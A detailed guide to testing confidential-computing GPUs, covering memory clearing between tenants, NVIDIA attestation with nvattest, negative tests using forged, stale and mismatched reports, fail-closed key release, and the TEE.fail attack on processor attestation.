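When a session ends, the next user of the accelerator must not be able to read the previous user's data. Nertney and Mandakolathur state that the chip's session keys are destroyed when the virtual machine is torn down or the GPU is reset. Gu and colleagues, drawing on NVIDIA's patents, add that a security processor deletes the keys and wipes the memory before it becomes visible on the bus again. The driver also erases memory in pieces as it is freed.

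The tester fills protected memory with numbered markers, as in the isolation test, then ends the session and searches. The ways of ending it exercise different parts of the system, so each needs its own run:

- The program exits, and another program starts in the same virtual machine.
- The virtual machine shuts down normally, and the host assigns the accelerator to another one.
- The host kills the virtual machine without warning, so its driver has no chance to clean up.
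- The host performs a function-level reset while the workload is running.
- The host turns confidential mode off and resets the accelerator.

To search for the markers as the next user, the tester starts a new virtual machine, claims as much accelerator memory as possible and reads it before writing anything. If the search finds nothing, this user received clean memory, but the tester cannot tell when it was erased, because the new driver may have cleared it on arrival. The tester can settle this in the run that turns confidential mode off, by having the host read the accelerator's memory directly through the PCIe window after the reset and before any driver loads. If the markers are still there, the reset did not erase them.

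As a control, the tester repeats the sequence with protection off throughout and no reset. If the search finds the markers, it works and the markers do not fade by themselves. If it does not find them, an ordinary driver may already clear freed memory, so the tester has to confirm that the search works by running it while the program is still active. A power cycle is a poor test of erasure because memory chips lose their contents without power anyway.

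The search for leftover data may miss some areas of memory. Asad and Grunseid found that the driver on a B200 in confidential mode reserves about 700 MB for its own use, which an ordinary program probably cannot claim. Small, fast memories inside the computing units can also hold data, so the tester should fill and search them with a separate program. Asad and Grunseid also found that a GPU can show 100 per cent utilisation after earlier programs have finished, which is not evidence of leaked data. They advise rebooting between performance runs, but rebooting before the search would spoil a leftover-data test.

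Old ciphertext may remain in the staging buffer, which is harmless if the keys are gone. The tester can save some of it, start a new session and replace fresh ciphertext with the saved copy, which the accelerator must reject.

A cloud customer can test whether the provider clears accelerator memory between rentals by writing a marker to it, giving up the machine, renting another and searching for the marker. The result means little unless both rentals used the same accelerator, which the customer can check by comparing the device certificates. The search program should count any other non-zero values without saving them, since they could belong to another customer. If the marker turns up on the same device, the provider's clearing procedure has failed.

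### Several tenants on one machine or one chip

A server can host several confidential virtual machines at once. NVIDIA added support for this in August 2025, with one whole GPU for each virtual machine, according to its *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes*. The owner should run the leftover-data test by moving a GPU from one tenant to another while the other tenants stay active. This could reveal errors in memory clearing that do not appear on an otherwise idle server.

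Partitioning divides one accelerator between tenants. NVIDIA's version, Multi-Instance GPU, gives each partition its own share of memory and computing units. The confidential modes in Nertney and Mandakolathur's white paper all assign whole GPUs, and the security firm CENSUS could not enable partitioning. A buyer who needs confidential partitions should therefore require a demonstration on the exact model and driver before ordering.

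The owner tests a partitioned chip by having one tenant fill its partition with markers while a second tenant searches all the memory it can claim. The owner then deletes both partitions, creates new ones with different boundaries and repeats the search, because memory that belonged to one tenant may now belong to the other.

Partitions can also reveal when a tenant is active, even if they don't expose its data. Gu and colleagues cite earlier research that challenged the isolation of NVIDIA's partitions through the caches that translate memory addresses. In a simple check, one tenant alternates between heavy work and idleness in a secret random order while another times its own memory accesses. If the second tenant can recover the order better than by guessing, the partitions share something that reveals activity, and the buyer can treat this as a metadata leak. Researchers also showed in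 2026 that repeatedly accessing the memory of some GPUs can flip bits in neighbouring cells, so a buyer who plans to share a card should ask the maker whether that model is vulnerable.

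## Checking that a genuine device produces a valid attestation report

Every isolation result depends on the attestation report saved with it. The tester therefore has to confirm that a genuine device produces a valid report and know which parts of the system the report covers. NVIDIA's scheme has public tools, and outside researchers have traced how it works on the H100. According to NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*, the process and the format of the result are the same on Blackwell for a single GPU.

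### One verification from nonce to verdict

The tester generates a nonce of 32 random bytes, preferably on their own computer, and sends it to the confidential virtual machine. The driver there passes the nonce to the GPU and requests a signed report.

The verifier first establishes whose key signed the report. As Gu and colleagues describe, it collects a chain of five certificates. The GPU supplies the last two, and the driver supplies the other three, including NVIDIA's root certificate. A tampered driver could supply a false root with false certificates beneath it, so the verifier discards the root it receives and uses its own copy of NVIDIA's.

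It then uses the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) to check with an NVIDIA service whether any certificate in the chain has been revoked. The service signs each response, which includes a nonce.

Next, the verifier checks the report's signature and nonce. The report contains 64 measurement records, each with a hash, its size and its type. According to CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), these records cover the VBIOS (firmware stored on the card), the firmware that the driver loads at start-up, and the chip's fuses, which hold permanent settings. A separate block in the report identifies the driver and VBIOS versions.

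The verifier uses those versions to fetch two signed files of reference values from NVIDIA, one for the driver's firmware and one for the VBIOS. NVIDIA calls these reference integrity manifest (RIM) files. Each has its own certificate chain, which the verifier checks in the same way. Finally, the verifier compares the records with the values that the files allow and fails the device if there is any mismatch.

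| Step | What a pass shows | What the tester records |
|---|---|---|
| Nonce | The GPU produced the report after this request | Nonce, time and the computer that generated it |
| Certificate chain | NVIDIA issued this chip's identity | All five certificates and the verifier's own root |
| Revocation check | NVIDIA had not withdrawn a certificate at that time | The service's answers, with the time |
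| Report signature | The chip's key signed the report, and nobody has changed it since | The raw report |
| Measurement records | The verifier could read the report | All 64 records, including those that match |
| Reference files | NVIDIA published these values for these versions | Both files, with their hashes and dates |
| Comparison | The measured firmware and settings match a state that NVIDIA approves | Verifier version; both values for any mismatch |
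| Verdict | The device passed all the checks above | The full result |

IETF's *NVIDIA Endorsement Distribution API* includes a sample response for a network card. The response gives the reference file's SHA-256 hash and the date the file was last updated. A tester who records both can later check whether NVIDIA has replaced the reference values.

### Running nvattest and reading its result

NVIDIA's current command-line tool for this check is nvattest. NVIDIA describes the software behind it as the successor to the Python tools in its nvTrust collection, which older guides still use. The tool supports Ubuntu 22.04 and 24.04 for confidential computing. Google distributes a different program also called nvattest, so the test record should include the tool's source as well as its version.

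The tester can collect the evidence and check it in separate steps:

```
TESTNONCE=$(openssl rand -hex 32)
nvattest collect-evidence --device gpu --nonce "$TESTNONCE" --format json > evidence.json
nvattest attest --device gpu --nonce "$TESTNONCE" --gpu-evidence-source file --gpu-evidence-file evidence.json --format json > result.json
```

According to NVIDIA's *Command Reference*, anyone who checks a saved file must supply its nonce. The tester can run the last command on another computer, and a supplier who disputes a failure can check the same evidence.

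The result contains an overall verdict and a set of claims for each device. Intel (2026) publishes a full sample for two Blackwell GPUs. The sample comes from Intel's attestation service, but its GPU claims follow version 3.0 of NVIDIA's format, which nvattest also uses. The table shows the main GPU claims, with meanings from NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, omitting the prefixes "x-nvidia-" and "x-nvidia-gpu-" from their names.

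| Claim | Value in the sample | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| overall-att-result | true | The attestation succeeded for the whole request |
| hwmodel, ueid | GB100; a 48-digit number | The chip's model and its individual identifier |
| attestation-report-nonce-match | true | The report contains the nonce from this request |
| attestation-report-cert-chain | valid; revocation status "good"; expires in 9999 | The device's certificates are in order |
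| attestation-report-cert-chain-fwid-match | true | The certificate and the report identify the same firmware |
| attestation-report-signature-verified | true | The signature on the report is valid |
| driver-rim-signature-verified, vbios-rim-signature-verified | true | NVIDIA's signatures on both reference files are valid |
| measres | success | The measurements match the reference values |
| secboot, dbgstat | true; disabled | Secure boot is on and debugging is off |
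| driver-version, vbios-version | 590.48.01; 97.00.D9.00.35 | The versions that the verifier looked up |
| attestation-warning | null | No certificate is on temporary hold |

A machine can pass attestation without meeting the contract, because NVIDIA may approve many firmware versions and the buyer may have agreed to only one. The tester can enforce the agreed version by giving nvattest a policy file. NVIDIA's example policy requires only that each device is a GPU with secure boot on and debugging off, so the buyer has to add the firmware versions. If the attestation result doesn't match the policy, the tool returns a separate error code. For example, in *CPU attestation failure in AMD SEV SNP CVM + H100*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, an older tool reported that the GPU had attested successfully and then rejected the same result under the policy.

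Version 3.0 has no claim that directly shows whether confidential mode is on. NVIDIA lists development mode as one cause of a measurement mismatch, so the measurements reflect at least that setting. But nvattest can also attest GPUs that are not in confidential mode. An owner can check whether the report distinguishes the two by attesting the same GPU with the mode on and then off, and comparing all 64 records. If the records match and both runs pass, the report is not evidence of the mode, and the owner has to rely on the status command inside the virtual machine.

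An unchanged machine could also fail attestation after the certificates for its reference files expire. In Intel's sample, they expire in October and December 2027. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* tells users with expired certificates to update to a version with valid ones. A buyer who plans to keep one firmware version for years should ask NVIDIA whether it will renew the certificates.

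NVIDIA's current tool does not automatically set the GPU's "ready" flag after a successful check, so someone has to set it. CENSUS found that the flag does not appear in the attestation report, so the tester should record separately when it was set and by which program.

### Checking locally or through a service

NVIDIA issues the certificates and publishes the reference values whichever method the buyer chooses. The method determines who compares the report with those values and what happens when a connection fails.

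| Method | Who gives the verdict on the GPU | Connection needed |
|---|---|---|
| nvattest with the local verifier | Software that the buyer runs | NVIDIA's reference-value and revocation services |
| NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) | NVIDIA | NVIDIA's services |
| Intel Trust Authority | NVIDIA, through Intel; Intel also checks the processor | Intel's and NVIDIA's services |
| Trust Outpost | NVIDIA's software on the buyer's premises | Can work on an isolated network with cached data |

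NVIDIA's *Integration Options* rates the remote service "highest" for security and local checking "high". Remote checking is safer when the virtual machine is under suspicion, because software inside it could fake a local pass. The tester can get the same protection by checking the saved evidence on a separate computer. The remote service is the weaker choice for a buyer who wants a check independent of the seller, because NVIDIA makes the chip, sets the reference values and gives the verdict.

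Intel's service produces a combined result for the processor and up to eight GPUs. It checks the processor's evidence itself and forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA, so the buyer has to trust both companies. CENSUS advises customers to check the signature on Intel's result and compare its contents with the original processor evidence, because otherwise they are trusting the service instead of the hardware. CENSUS found a non-malicious bug in this process and reported it to Intel. The combined check also did not work on Google Cloud in April 2025, so CENSUS attested the processor and the GPU separately.

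If NVIDIA's service is down, Intel's service issues no result, and the nonce can expire before a slow response arrives. Intel recommends supplying an NVIDIA service key because NVIDIA may limit requests without one. Intel's optional local GPU verifier does not call NVIDIA's remote service, but it still fetches reference values and revocation data from NVIDIA.

NVIDIA's guidance on working without a network has been inconsistent. On an older version of its integration page, NVIDIA said that local checking needed no network after initial setup. But NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* shows the local verifier using NVIDIA's online services for reference values and revocation. On an isolated machine, the revocation request times out.

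The easiest way to check a quarantined machine is to generate the nonce on a connected computer, carry it to the isolated machine, collect the evidence there and bring the file back for checking. This suits a one-time acceptance test but not a key server that needs a new verdict at every start. For regular use, NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, which stores reference values and revocation data on site and requires an agreement with NVIDIA. The revocation data is only as current as the last update, so the buyer should set a maximum age for it.

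### The host-side driver is missing from the report

Attestation does not check the GPU's driver, even though the result contains the words "driver" and "driver version". In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, another thread on NVIDIA's forum, a user compiled a modified kernel driver, loaded it and found that verification still passed.

According to a reply, every measurement still matched because the user had changed the driver but not the firmware. The driver carries firmware that it loads onto the GPU, and the GPU measures that firmware. The driver itself runs on the CPU, inside the virtual machine, so the GPU cannot measure it.

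The GPU's report does not cover the driver, which is a serious gap because the driver negotiates the session keys with the GPU and handles data before it is encrypted. A malicious driver could leak the keys and the data while the GPU's report was still valid. The processor's attestation therefore has to cover the driver.

On Intel TDX, a register called MRTD holds the measurement of the virtual machine's first firmware. Four runtime registers, RTMR0 to RTMR3, can hold measurements of what loads afterwards. The driver has to be part of these runtime measurements, and MRTD alone is not enough. CENSUS suggests two Linux functions for this purpose:

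- Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) hashes files as the system loads them, including the driver.
- dm-verity checks each disk block against a tree of hashes. If the measured start-up chain includes the hash at the top of the tree, it also fixes the driver stored on that disk.

According to Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation*, users can also add their own measurements to RTMR3. A start-up program could add the driver's hash before loading the driver, provided the earlier measurements cover the program.

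According to Google, the processor's own report on AMD machines covers the hardware and firmware environment. Measurements of the boot loader and kernel come from a virtual TPM, which Google runs in software. A customer who relies on that TPM's measurements to check the driver is trusting the cloud provider. The alternative is to include the driver's hash in a chain that starts with the AMD processor's report.

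Google also recommends Secure Boot, which lets the virtual machine load only drivers signed by the Linux distribution. This would normally block a home-made driver but accept any correctly signed version, so the buyer still needs a measurement to confirm that the agreed version is loaded.

The buyer needs reference values for these processor-side measurements too, and can calculate some of them in advance. CENSUS built a virtual machine image from a known Ubuntu release, calculated the expected measurements and matched RTMR1 exactly. It could also reproduce MRTD with a Google tool, although Google does not publish the source code of the firmware that MRTD measures.

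The forum case makes a useful acceptance test. The tester adds a harmless log message to NVIDIA's open-source driver, turns off Secure Boot in the virtual machine and loads the modified driver. GPU attestation should still pass, but the processor-side check should fail and the key server should withhold the decryption key. If the server releases the key, the buyer's system is not checking the driver.

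*TDX+C-GPU EAR profile* (2026), an IETF draft on combining processor and GPU attestation results, treats each result as valid only for the moment when the evidence was collected. Adding a GPU later requires a new attestation of the whole system. The switches between GPUs need their own reports, which nvattest can request. A GPU's report does not prove that the GPU is attached to the virtual machine presenting the report, so this requires a separate test.

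### When a genuine device fails

A failed verification can mean that someone has altered the device, but a known fault, a missing file or a broken connection can also cause it. The tester should save the failed result before resetting anything, because a reset may remove the cause.

Google documents one false failure in which the record at index 9 does not match its reference value. It advises customers to stop the virtual machine completely and start it again, and says that rebooting from inside the machine does not help.

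*Recurring firmware measurement mismatch at index 9 after VM reboot on GCP*, a report by the user lripoll96 on NVIDIA's nvTrust project, describes an H100 in an Intel TDX machine. Attestation failed on 19 February 2026 after a reboot, passed on 1 March after a full stop and start, and failed again on 2 March after another reboot. The signature, nonce, certificates and versions were correct. Only record 9 differed, and it had the same wrong value both times.

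The repeated value suggests a consistent difference in how the chip starts and makes random corruption unlikely. The VBIOS was older than the minimum NVIDIA set for the H100 in August 2025, but age alone can't explain the failure, because the same version passed after a full start. The reference files give the records generic names, so a tester can see that record 9 changed but not which component it describes.

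The acceptance policy should not ignore record 9, because a real attack on whatever it measures would then pass. The tester should require a clean result after the full restart. A cloud customer should also compare the device certificates from before and after the restart, since the provider may have assigned a different GPU. If so, the new result does not clear the first GPU.

Repaired memory can also cause a false failure. NVIDIA can permanently switch off a faulty memory channel on some Hopper GPUs by programming fuses. This changes the chip's measurements, and drivers older than 550.127.05 do not recognise the new values. Updating the driver should fix this. However, NVIDIA carries out this repair during diagnostics before a possible return, so a buyer who finds it on a card sold as new should ask the supplier about the card's history.

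Attestation can fail because the verifier has no reference file for the device's firmware version. In *H200 Confidential Compute Fully Supported?*, a prospective buyer found that NVIDIA's service lacked a reference file for one H200 firmware version but had one for a newer version. Such a failure is not evidence against the chip, but the delivery still does not meet a criterion that requires a valid attestation, and the supplier should provide a firmware version that NVIDIA supports.

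When NVIDIA's remote service cannot complete a check, it returns an error code and an empty set of claims. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* for its Python tools lists both harmless and serious causes for these errors. Code 5008 means the service could not download a reference file, while 5002 means a certificate has been revoked. A script that treats every code above 5000 as an outage and keeps retrying could therefore hide a revoked certificate.

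| Result | Likely cause | What to do | Outcome if it continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout, or failure to download a file | Network or service fault | Check the saved evidence again later | Inconclusive |
| No reference file for this version | Unsupported or very new version | Confirm the version; ask the supplier for a supported one | Fail on the version, not on the chip's identity |
| Reference file's certificate expired or revoked | Outdated or withdrawn driver or VBIOS | Install a valid version and repeat | Fail on the version |
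| Measurements differ, but signature and certificates are valid | Development mode, known fault, unsupported version or altered device | Check the mode and versions, reset the GPU, reload the driver and repeat | Fail |
| Report signature invalid | Corruption, software fault or tampering | Collect a new report with a new nonce | Fail |
| Device certificate revoked | NVIDIA no longer vouches for the device | Stop using it | Fail; ask for a replacement |

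An owner with several cards can narrow down the cause of a mismatch by testing a second card of the same model with the same firmware, driver and settings. If only one card fails, the fault is probably in that card. If all fail at the same record, the software or the reference file is a more likely cause, although tampering could also affect a whole shipment.

lripoll96's output contains one more trap. The claims for secure boot and debugging were empty, which another participant had described as a known NVIDIA issue. An empty value does not show that debugging was on. But it doesn't show that debugging was off either, so the tester should not count it as a pass.

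### Other devices and other makers

The same sequence can work for any device that supports signed measurements under the SPDM standard. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* applies it to the company's network cards and sixth-generation NVLink switches, with reference values in a standard format called CoRIM. NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists what each record measures for one of these cards, the ConnectX-8. With a similar list for the GPU, a tester could tell whether a mismatch at index 9 concerned firmware code or a setting.

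Before ordering an accelerator from another maker, the buyer should ask for a sample report from the exact model, the root certificate, a way to check for revocation, signed reference values and a verifier that the buyer can run. A valid report from the server's processor cannot replace one from the accelerator.

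## Checking that false, stale and borrowed reports are refused

The tester has to present bad reports as well as good ones, because a program that returned "valid" for every request would pass every test that uses a correct report from a genuine device. It would also accept a forged report, a report from last month and a report from someone else's machine. As a control, the tester runs a valid report through the same installation before and after each bad one.

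Suppliers may leave out the negative tests. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* is a form for recording a tested system. The version for confidential containers lists five negative tests, including a modified guest image, a GPU outside confidential mode and expired verification data, with the requirement that "all must fail closed". In the version for confidential virtual machines, the field for "positive/negative tests" contains only positive ones. The machine must boot, attest, receive a test key and answer requests, all of which it could do even if its verifier accepted everything.

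### Reports the verifier should refuse

A refusal shows that a check works only if that check caused the refusal. If the tester damages the first bytes of a report, the verifier may refuse it because the format is unreadable, without ever checking the signature. Each bad report should therefore differ from a valid one in a single respect, and the verifier's stated reason for refusing it should match that difference. NVIDIA's nvattest tool suits these tests because it accepts saved reports and lets the tester set the addresses of the reference-value and revocation services.

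The numbers in the table are the error codes that NVIDIA lists for its remote verification service.

| What the verifier receives | How to set it up | Expected refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Reused nonce | Check a saved report against a newly generated nonce | Nonce does not match (4010) |
| Altered report | Change one byte in the measurements of a saved report | Invalid signature (4013) |
| Unknown certificate chain | Sign a copy of a report with the tester's own key and certificates | Chain does not belong to NVIDIA (4007 or 4014) |
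| Revoked certificate | Use a report from a revoked device, supplied by the maker | Certificate revoked (5002) |
| Development mode | Switch the GPU to this mode and request a new report | Measurements do not match |
| Unapproved firmware | Use a valid report with a version that the buyer's policy excludes | Policy mismatch |
| Expired reference values | Set the local verifier's clock past the expiry date | Certificate expired (4011) |
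| Missing reference values | Direct the verifier to a server without the file | File not found (5009) or download failed (5008) |
| Unreachable revocation service | Block the service's address | Error contacting the service (5001) |

NVIDIA wrote this list of codes for its older Python tools, and one entry still gives Ampere and Hopper as the only supported GPU generations. NVIDIA's current toolkit uses names such as NVAT_RC_GPU_EVIDENCE_NONCE_MISMATCH. The buyer and supplier should agree on the expected codes for the delivered version before the test.

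Software that the buyer has written can fail to reject a reused nonce. The file that nvattest saves contains both the nonce and the report. If a key server checks the report against the nonce in this file, instead of the one it issued, the two would always match and the server would accept old reports. The tester should therefore send the old file to the key server as well as to nvattest.

Few buyers will have a GPU with a revoked certificate. If the maker can't supply a report from one, the tester can at least check how the verifier handles false answers about revocation. One test replays a saved "good" answer, and another sends an answer signed by an unknown party. NVIDIA's result format has separate fields for these two problems. It also has a warning field for certificates NVIDIA has put on hold, and the buyer's policy should refuse any device with that field filled.

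Changing the clock may also cause the certificate that secures the web connection to expire, which can lead to a refusal for the wrong reason. The tester should therefore look for the status "expired" on the reference file's own certificate.

The buyer's policy also needs testing. NVIDIA's example policy defaults to "false", so nvattest refuses any result that does not meet the policy's conditions. But the policy checks those conditions for each device in a list, so an empty list passes. NVIDIA's remote service returns an empty set of claims when a check fails. nvattest should stop at the error code before applying the policy, but another program that uses the same policy might not. The policy should require the expected number of GPUs, and the tester should try it with an empty list and with blank fields for secure boot and debugging.

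A cloud customer can run most of these tests on saved reports. The development mode test is an exception because switching that mode on requires access to the host. The provider could instead supply a report generated in that mode, along with its nonce.

### NVIDIA's nine acceptance tests

NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* is part of a reference architecture for confidential virtual machines that NVIDIA last updated in June 2026. In this design, a model provider delivers an encrypted model to a customer, who runs it on their own servers. A key server releases the decryption key only after attestation.

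| Test | Expected result | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Approved virtual machine starts | It attests and then receives a sample key | Verifier's decision, key server's audit log, guest logs |
| Unapproved guest image | No key | Refusal that identifies the image or measurement |
| Altered launch settings | No key if the firmware, virtual processors, kernel image, disk image or launch policy differs | Refusal that identifies the changed measurement |
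| GPU outside confidential mode | Launch, attestation or key release fails closed | State of the GPU or host, or reason for refusal |
| Expired or missing verification data | Attestation fails before key release | Verifier's error and the item concerned |
| Key server unavailable or refuses | Workload fails closed with a useful error | Error type, key, request and policy version |
| Model provider disables the key | Decryption fails at start-up | Refusal, policy version, start-up error |
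| Administrator tries SSH, debugging, the console or a memory dump | Attempt fails, or follows an emergency procedure that exposes no model or key | Refusal and a record without model data |
| Replacement of a model or key | New version approved, old key unavailable | New measurements and audit record |

The tester should change each of the five launch settings in a separate test, because a verifier could check the firmware and ignore the disk. Adding a virtual processor, or a harmless file to the disk image, is a large enough change.

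For a GPU outside confidential mode, NVIDIA allows the refusal to come from the host's launch software, the verifier or the key server. A refusal by the launch software to start the virtual machine is weak evidence, because the verifier has not examined anything and a hostile host would skip its own check. The tester should bypass that check, start the machine and confirm that the verifier or the key server refuses.

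The administrator test has a similar problem, since a host firewall does not stop the host's administrator. For the memory dump, the tester should let the command run and search the output for a marker, as in the isolation test. If the supplier relies on an emergency procedure, the contract should state who may start it and how the model owner learns of it.

Disabling a key affects a workload only at its next start, because a running workload already has the key in memory. NVIDIA's expected result covers only boot and start-up, so a model provider who needs to stop a running service should add a test for that.

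None of the nine tests replays an old report, alters a report or substitutes one from another machine. NVIDIA's parallel table for containers omits these tests too. Yet NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* states that the verifier rejects stale evidence and that the nonce prevents replay. A buyer who adds tests for stale reports is therefore only asking the supplier to demonstrate the documented design.

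The results also depend on the system. NVIDIA validated the architecture on servers with AMD processors and RTX PRO 6000 GPUs, using a verifier and key server from the security company Fortanix. A buyer with Intel processors, B200 GPUs or a different key server should run all nine tests again.

### Why a test key is a better end point than a verdict

A message on the screen shows only one program's conclusion. In *CPU attestation failure in AMD SEV SNP CVM + H100*, a success message appeared before the policy rejected the result, so a tester who stopped at that message would have recorded a pass.

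Releasing a key tests the whole sequence, including whether anything acts on the verdict. The key can be harmless:

1. The tester creates a random key and uses it to encrypt a file of random data.
2. The tester stores the key on the key server under the same policy that will protect the real model.
3. The approved virtual machine starts and requests the key. This run passes if the machine decrypts the file.
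4. The tester repeats the request with each bad report. These runs pass if the server withholds the key and its log gives the expected reason.

If the system fails, the tester has exposed only a random file, not the model's weights. Each run needs a new key, because a copy left over from an earlier run would let the virtual machine decrypt the file without requesting the key from the server. The policy version in the server's log should match the version assigned to the real key. Otherwise the test may have passed under stricter rules than those that will protect the model.

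### What fail closed requires at each step

To fail closed, every component has to treat "could not check" in the same way as "checked and refused":

- **Nonce.** If the verifier cannot issue a fresh nonce, it does not start the check or reuse an old one.
- **Evidence.** If either the processor's or the GPU's report is missing, the verifier refuses the whole request.
- **Verification data.** If reference values or revocation data are missing or too old, the verifier refuses and does not skip the comparison.
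- **Policy.** A blank field or an unknown value counts as a refusal.
- **Key release.** The key server confirms both the verdict and the requester's identity. A timeout means no key.
- **Workload.** Without the key, the service does not start. It does not fall back on an unencrypted copy or a saved key.

NVIDIA's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces* requires the key server to distinguish a denial from a "dependency error", such as an outage. Operators need the distinction because they can wait out an outage but have to investigate a denial. The server must withhold the key in both cases.

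The GPU's ready flag should also stay off until attestation succeeds. A tester should be careful about clearing it afterwards because, according to NVIDIA, doing so prevents the driver from loading until the whole virtual machine is reset.

An outage test has to outlast the retries in NVIDIA's tools, which return an error code only if the network fault persists. If the tester restores the connection during the retries, the final error never occurs, and the test doesn't show how the buyer's own scripts respond to it. Buyers who use Intel's attestation service with its optional local GPU verifier should test outages separately on that configuration, because Intel stated in June 2026 that its error handling was still being improved.

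Failing closed makes the system less available. CENSUS compares two ways of storing the key that unlocks a virtual machine's disk. With an external key server, the owner can withdraw access at any time, but a network fault can stop the workload from starting. With a virtual TPM, the virtual machine can create its own key and lock it to the machine's measured state. The machine can then start without a network, but nobody outside can revoke the key. A buyer who can't tolerate outages should choose openly between these designs rather than add an exception to the key server's policy, which would bring back the failure that the tests are meant to find.

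### When two valid reports come from different machines

The processor and the GPU sign separate reports, and both can be genuine even if they come from different machines. Suppose an attacker controls server A, whose GPU is unprotected, and can also request reports from server B, whose GPU is in confidential mode. The attacker forwards the verifier's nonce to B and submits B's GPU report together with A's processor report. Both reports have valid signatures and the correct nonce, but neither describes the GPU in A.

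Putting both results in one document does not solve this problem. Intel's service, for example, collects the two pieces of evidence independently and returns them in a single signed token. A shared nonce shows only that both devices answered the same request, which they would do in this example because the attacker forwarded it.

The usual protection is approved software inside the confidential virtual machine, which negotiates keys with the GPU itself and refuses to send data to a GPU that fails attestation. The processor's report shows that this software is running. Intel likewise states that a GPU's trust model relies on the processor to establish trust in the GPU. If the processor's measurements leave out the driver or the attestation program, this protection is missing.

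A hash can tie the processor's and GPU's reports together more directly. An Intel TDX report has a 64-byte field that software in the virtual machine can fill, which is enough for a 32-byte nonce and a 32-byte hash of the GPU's report. If someone substitutes another GPU's report, its hash will not match the one the processor signed. The verifier has to check the hash and confirm from the processor's measurements that approved software wrote it to the field.

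An owner with two servers can test the binding:

1. Request a nonce from the verifier for the first server.
2. Collect the first server's processor report and the second server's GPU report, both for that nonce.
3. Submit the two together. The verifier should refuse them, and the key server should withhold the test key.
4. Submit the first server's own two reports for a new nonce, as a control. The verifier should accept them.

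If the verifier accepts the mixed pair, the system relies entirely on the software in the virtual machine to choose the right GPU. The buyer can still accept this if the contract permits it and the processor-side tests are thorough.

Another, simpler defence uses the inventory made at delivery, which records which accelerators belong in which server. The owner can program the verifier to accept only those pairs, using the identifiers in the two reports. A GPU report from any other server would then fail, even if it is genuine. The owner has to update the list of pairs after every repair.

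### How CENSUS chained the two reports

Because Intel's combined check did not work on Google Cloud in April 2025, CENSUS built its own chain on early-access machines with Intel processors and H100 GPUs. A server program inside the confidential virtual machine answered requests from a client outside:

1. The client sends a nonce.
2. The server creates a key pair and a certificate that contains the nonce. It then obtains a processor report that includes the nonce and a hash of the certificate.
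3. The client checks Intel's signature, the measurements, the nonce and the hash. It now knows that the certificate belongs to the virtual machine that produced the report.
4. The client opens an encrypted connection and confirms that the server presents the same certificate.
5. The server creates a second nonce, checks that the GPU is in full confidential mode and ready, and has it attested.
6. The client checks the resulting token with NVIDIA's service and against its own policy. It then uploads the workload over the same connection.

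This chain ties the connection to the processor's report, so an attacker cannot redirect the client to another machine halfway through. The link to the GPU is weaker because the server creates the GPU's nonce, so the client has to rely on the server program for a fresh report from the right GPU. A buyer who copies the design should have the client supply this nonce. The processor's measurements should also cover the server program and the GPU driver. CENSUS installed its drivers with a script at first boot, after some measurements are taken.

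The driver instability that CENSUS reports occurred with version 565, which is newer than the 550 in NVIDIA's guide, and it crashed the virtual machine's kernel. A negative test that ends in such a crash is inconclusive, because the verifier never returned a reason for refusing the report.

The command to divide the H100 into partitions returned "Not Supported". CENSUS could not tell whether the cause was Google's machine type, the hardware or the driver. NVIDIA's 2026 configuration template lists partitioning as unsupported for GPUs in confidential mode, so Google's set-up was probably not the only obstacle. CENSUS expects each partition to have its own driver and keys. If a later product offers confidential partitions, the buyer should repeat the binding test for each partition.

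CENSUS advises comparing Intel's token with the original processor report, which leads to another negative test. The tester can give the key server a correctly signed token from an earlier session or a different virtual machine. The server should refuse it because its nonce and measurements do not match the current request.

A buyer who compares the token with the report must still trust Intel. CENSUS notes that Intel can derive the private key that certifies each processor's reports, so it could re-sign an altered report. CENSUS considers this unlikely, but no test by a buyer could rule it out.

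### A draft standard for combined reports

Staff at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA have proposed a common format for combined results. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) describes a token for Microsoft Azure with one section for the processor, one for the virtual machine and one for each GPU. The owner of a secret should release it only if the verifier trusts all the parts and has established that they belong together.

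The token can include a claim called "ear_all_submods_bound", which is "true", "false" or "unknown". This claim addresses the problem of mixed reports, but it is optional, and the draft does not specify how a verifier should establish it. A buyer's policy should accept only "true" and treat a missing claim as a refusal. The buyer should also run the test with two servers, because a value of "true" is reliable only if the verifier's check is sound.

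Kostal and colleagues assume that GPUs do not share confidential data over NVLink. Large models spread over several GPUs commonly depend on such sharing, so the buyer of an eight-GPU server can't assume that a token in this format covers the NVLink connections.

The sample token has an overall status of "affirming", the format's term for a positive verdict, but its individual sections list problems that a buyer should also check. In the processor's section, the platform's status is "OutOfDate", with two Intel security advisories listed as reasons. In the GPU's section, the verifier found no reference values for the fuses or for part of the firmware. The values in a sample may be arbitrary, but a policy that checks only the overall status would release a key to a machine with this token. The tester can use the sample as a negative test of the policy, which should refuse it if the contract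 requires current firmware and a full set of reference values.

The draft is a proposal by individuals, and the IETF has not endorsed it. The May 2026 version was due to expire on 22 November 2026, so a contract that refers to the format should name the version.

### TEE.fail and forged processor reports

All of these checks assume that only a genuine processor can sign a processor report. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security company demonstrated an attack, TEE.fail, that breaks this assumption. Chuang, Seto and colleagues report in *Poster* that they used physical access to a server to obtain attestation keys from Intel processors whose status was fully trusted and up to date. With such a key, they could sign false reports that passed verification.

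Chuang and colleagues also defeated GPU attestation by presenting a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own. They then ran two applications, a programming notebook and a front end for a language model, without any hardware protection, and NVIDIA's attestation still passed. Because the processor report was false, there was no evidence that approved software was choosing and checking the GPU.

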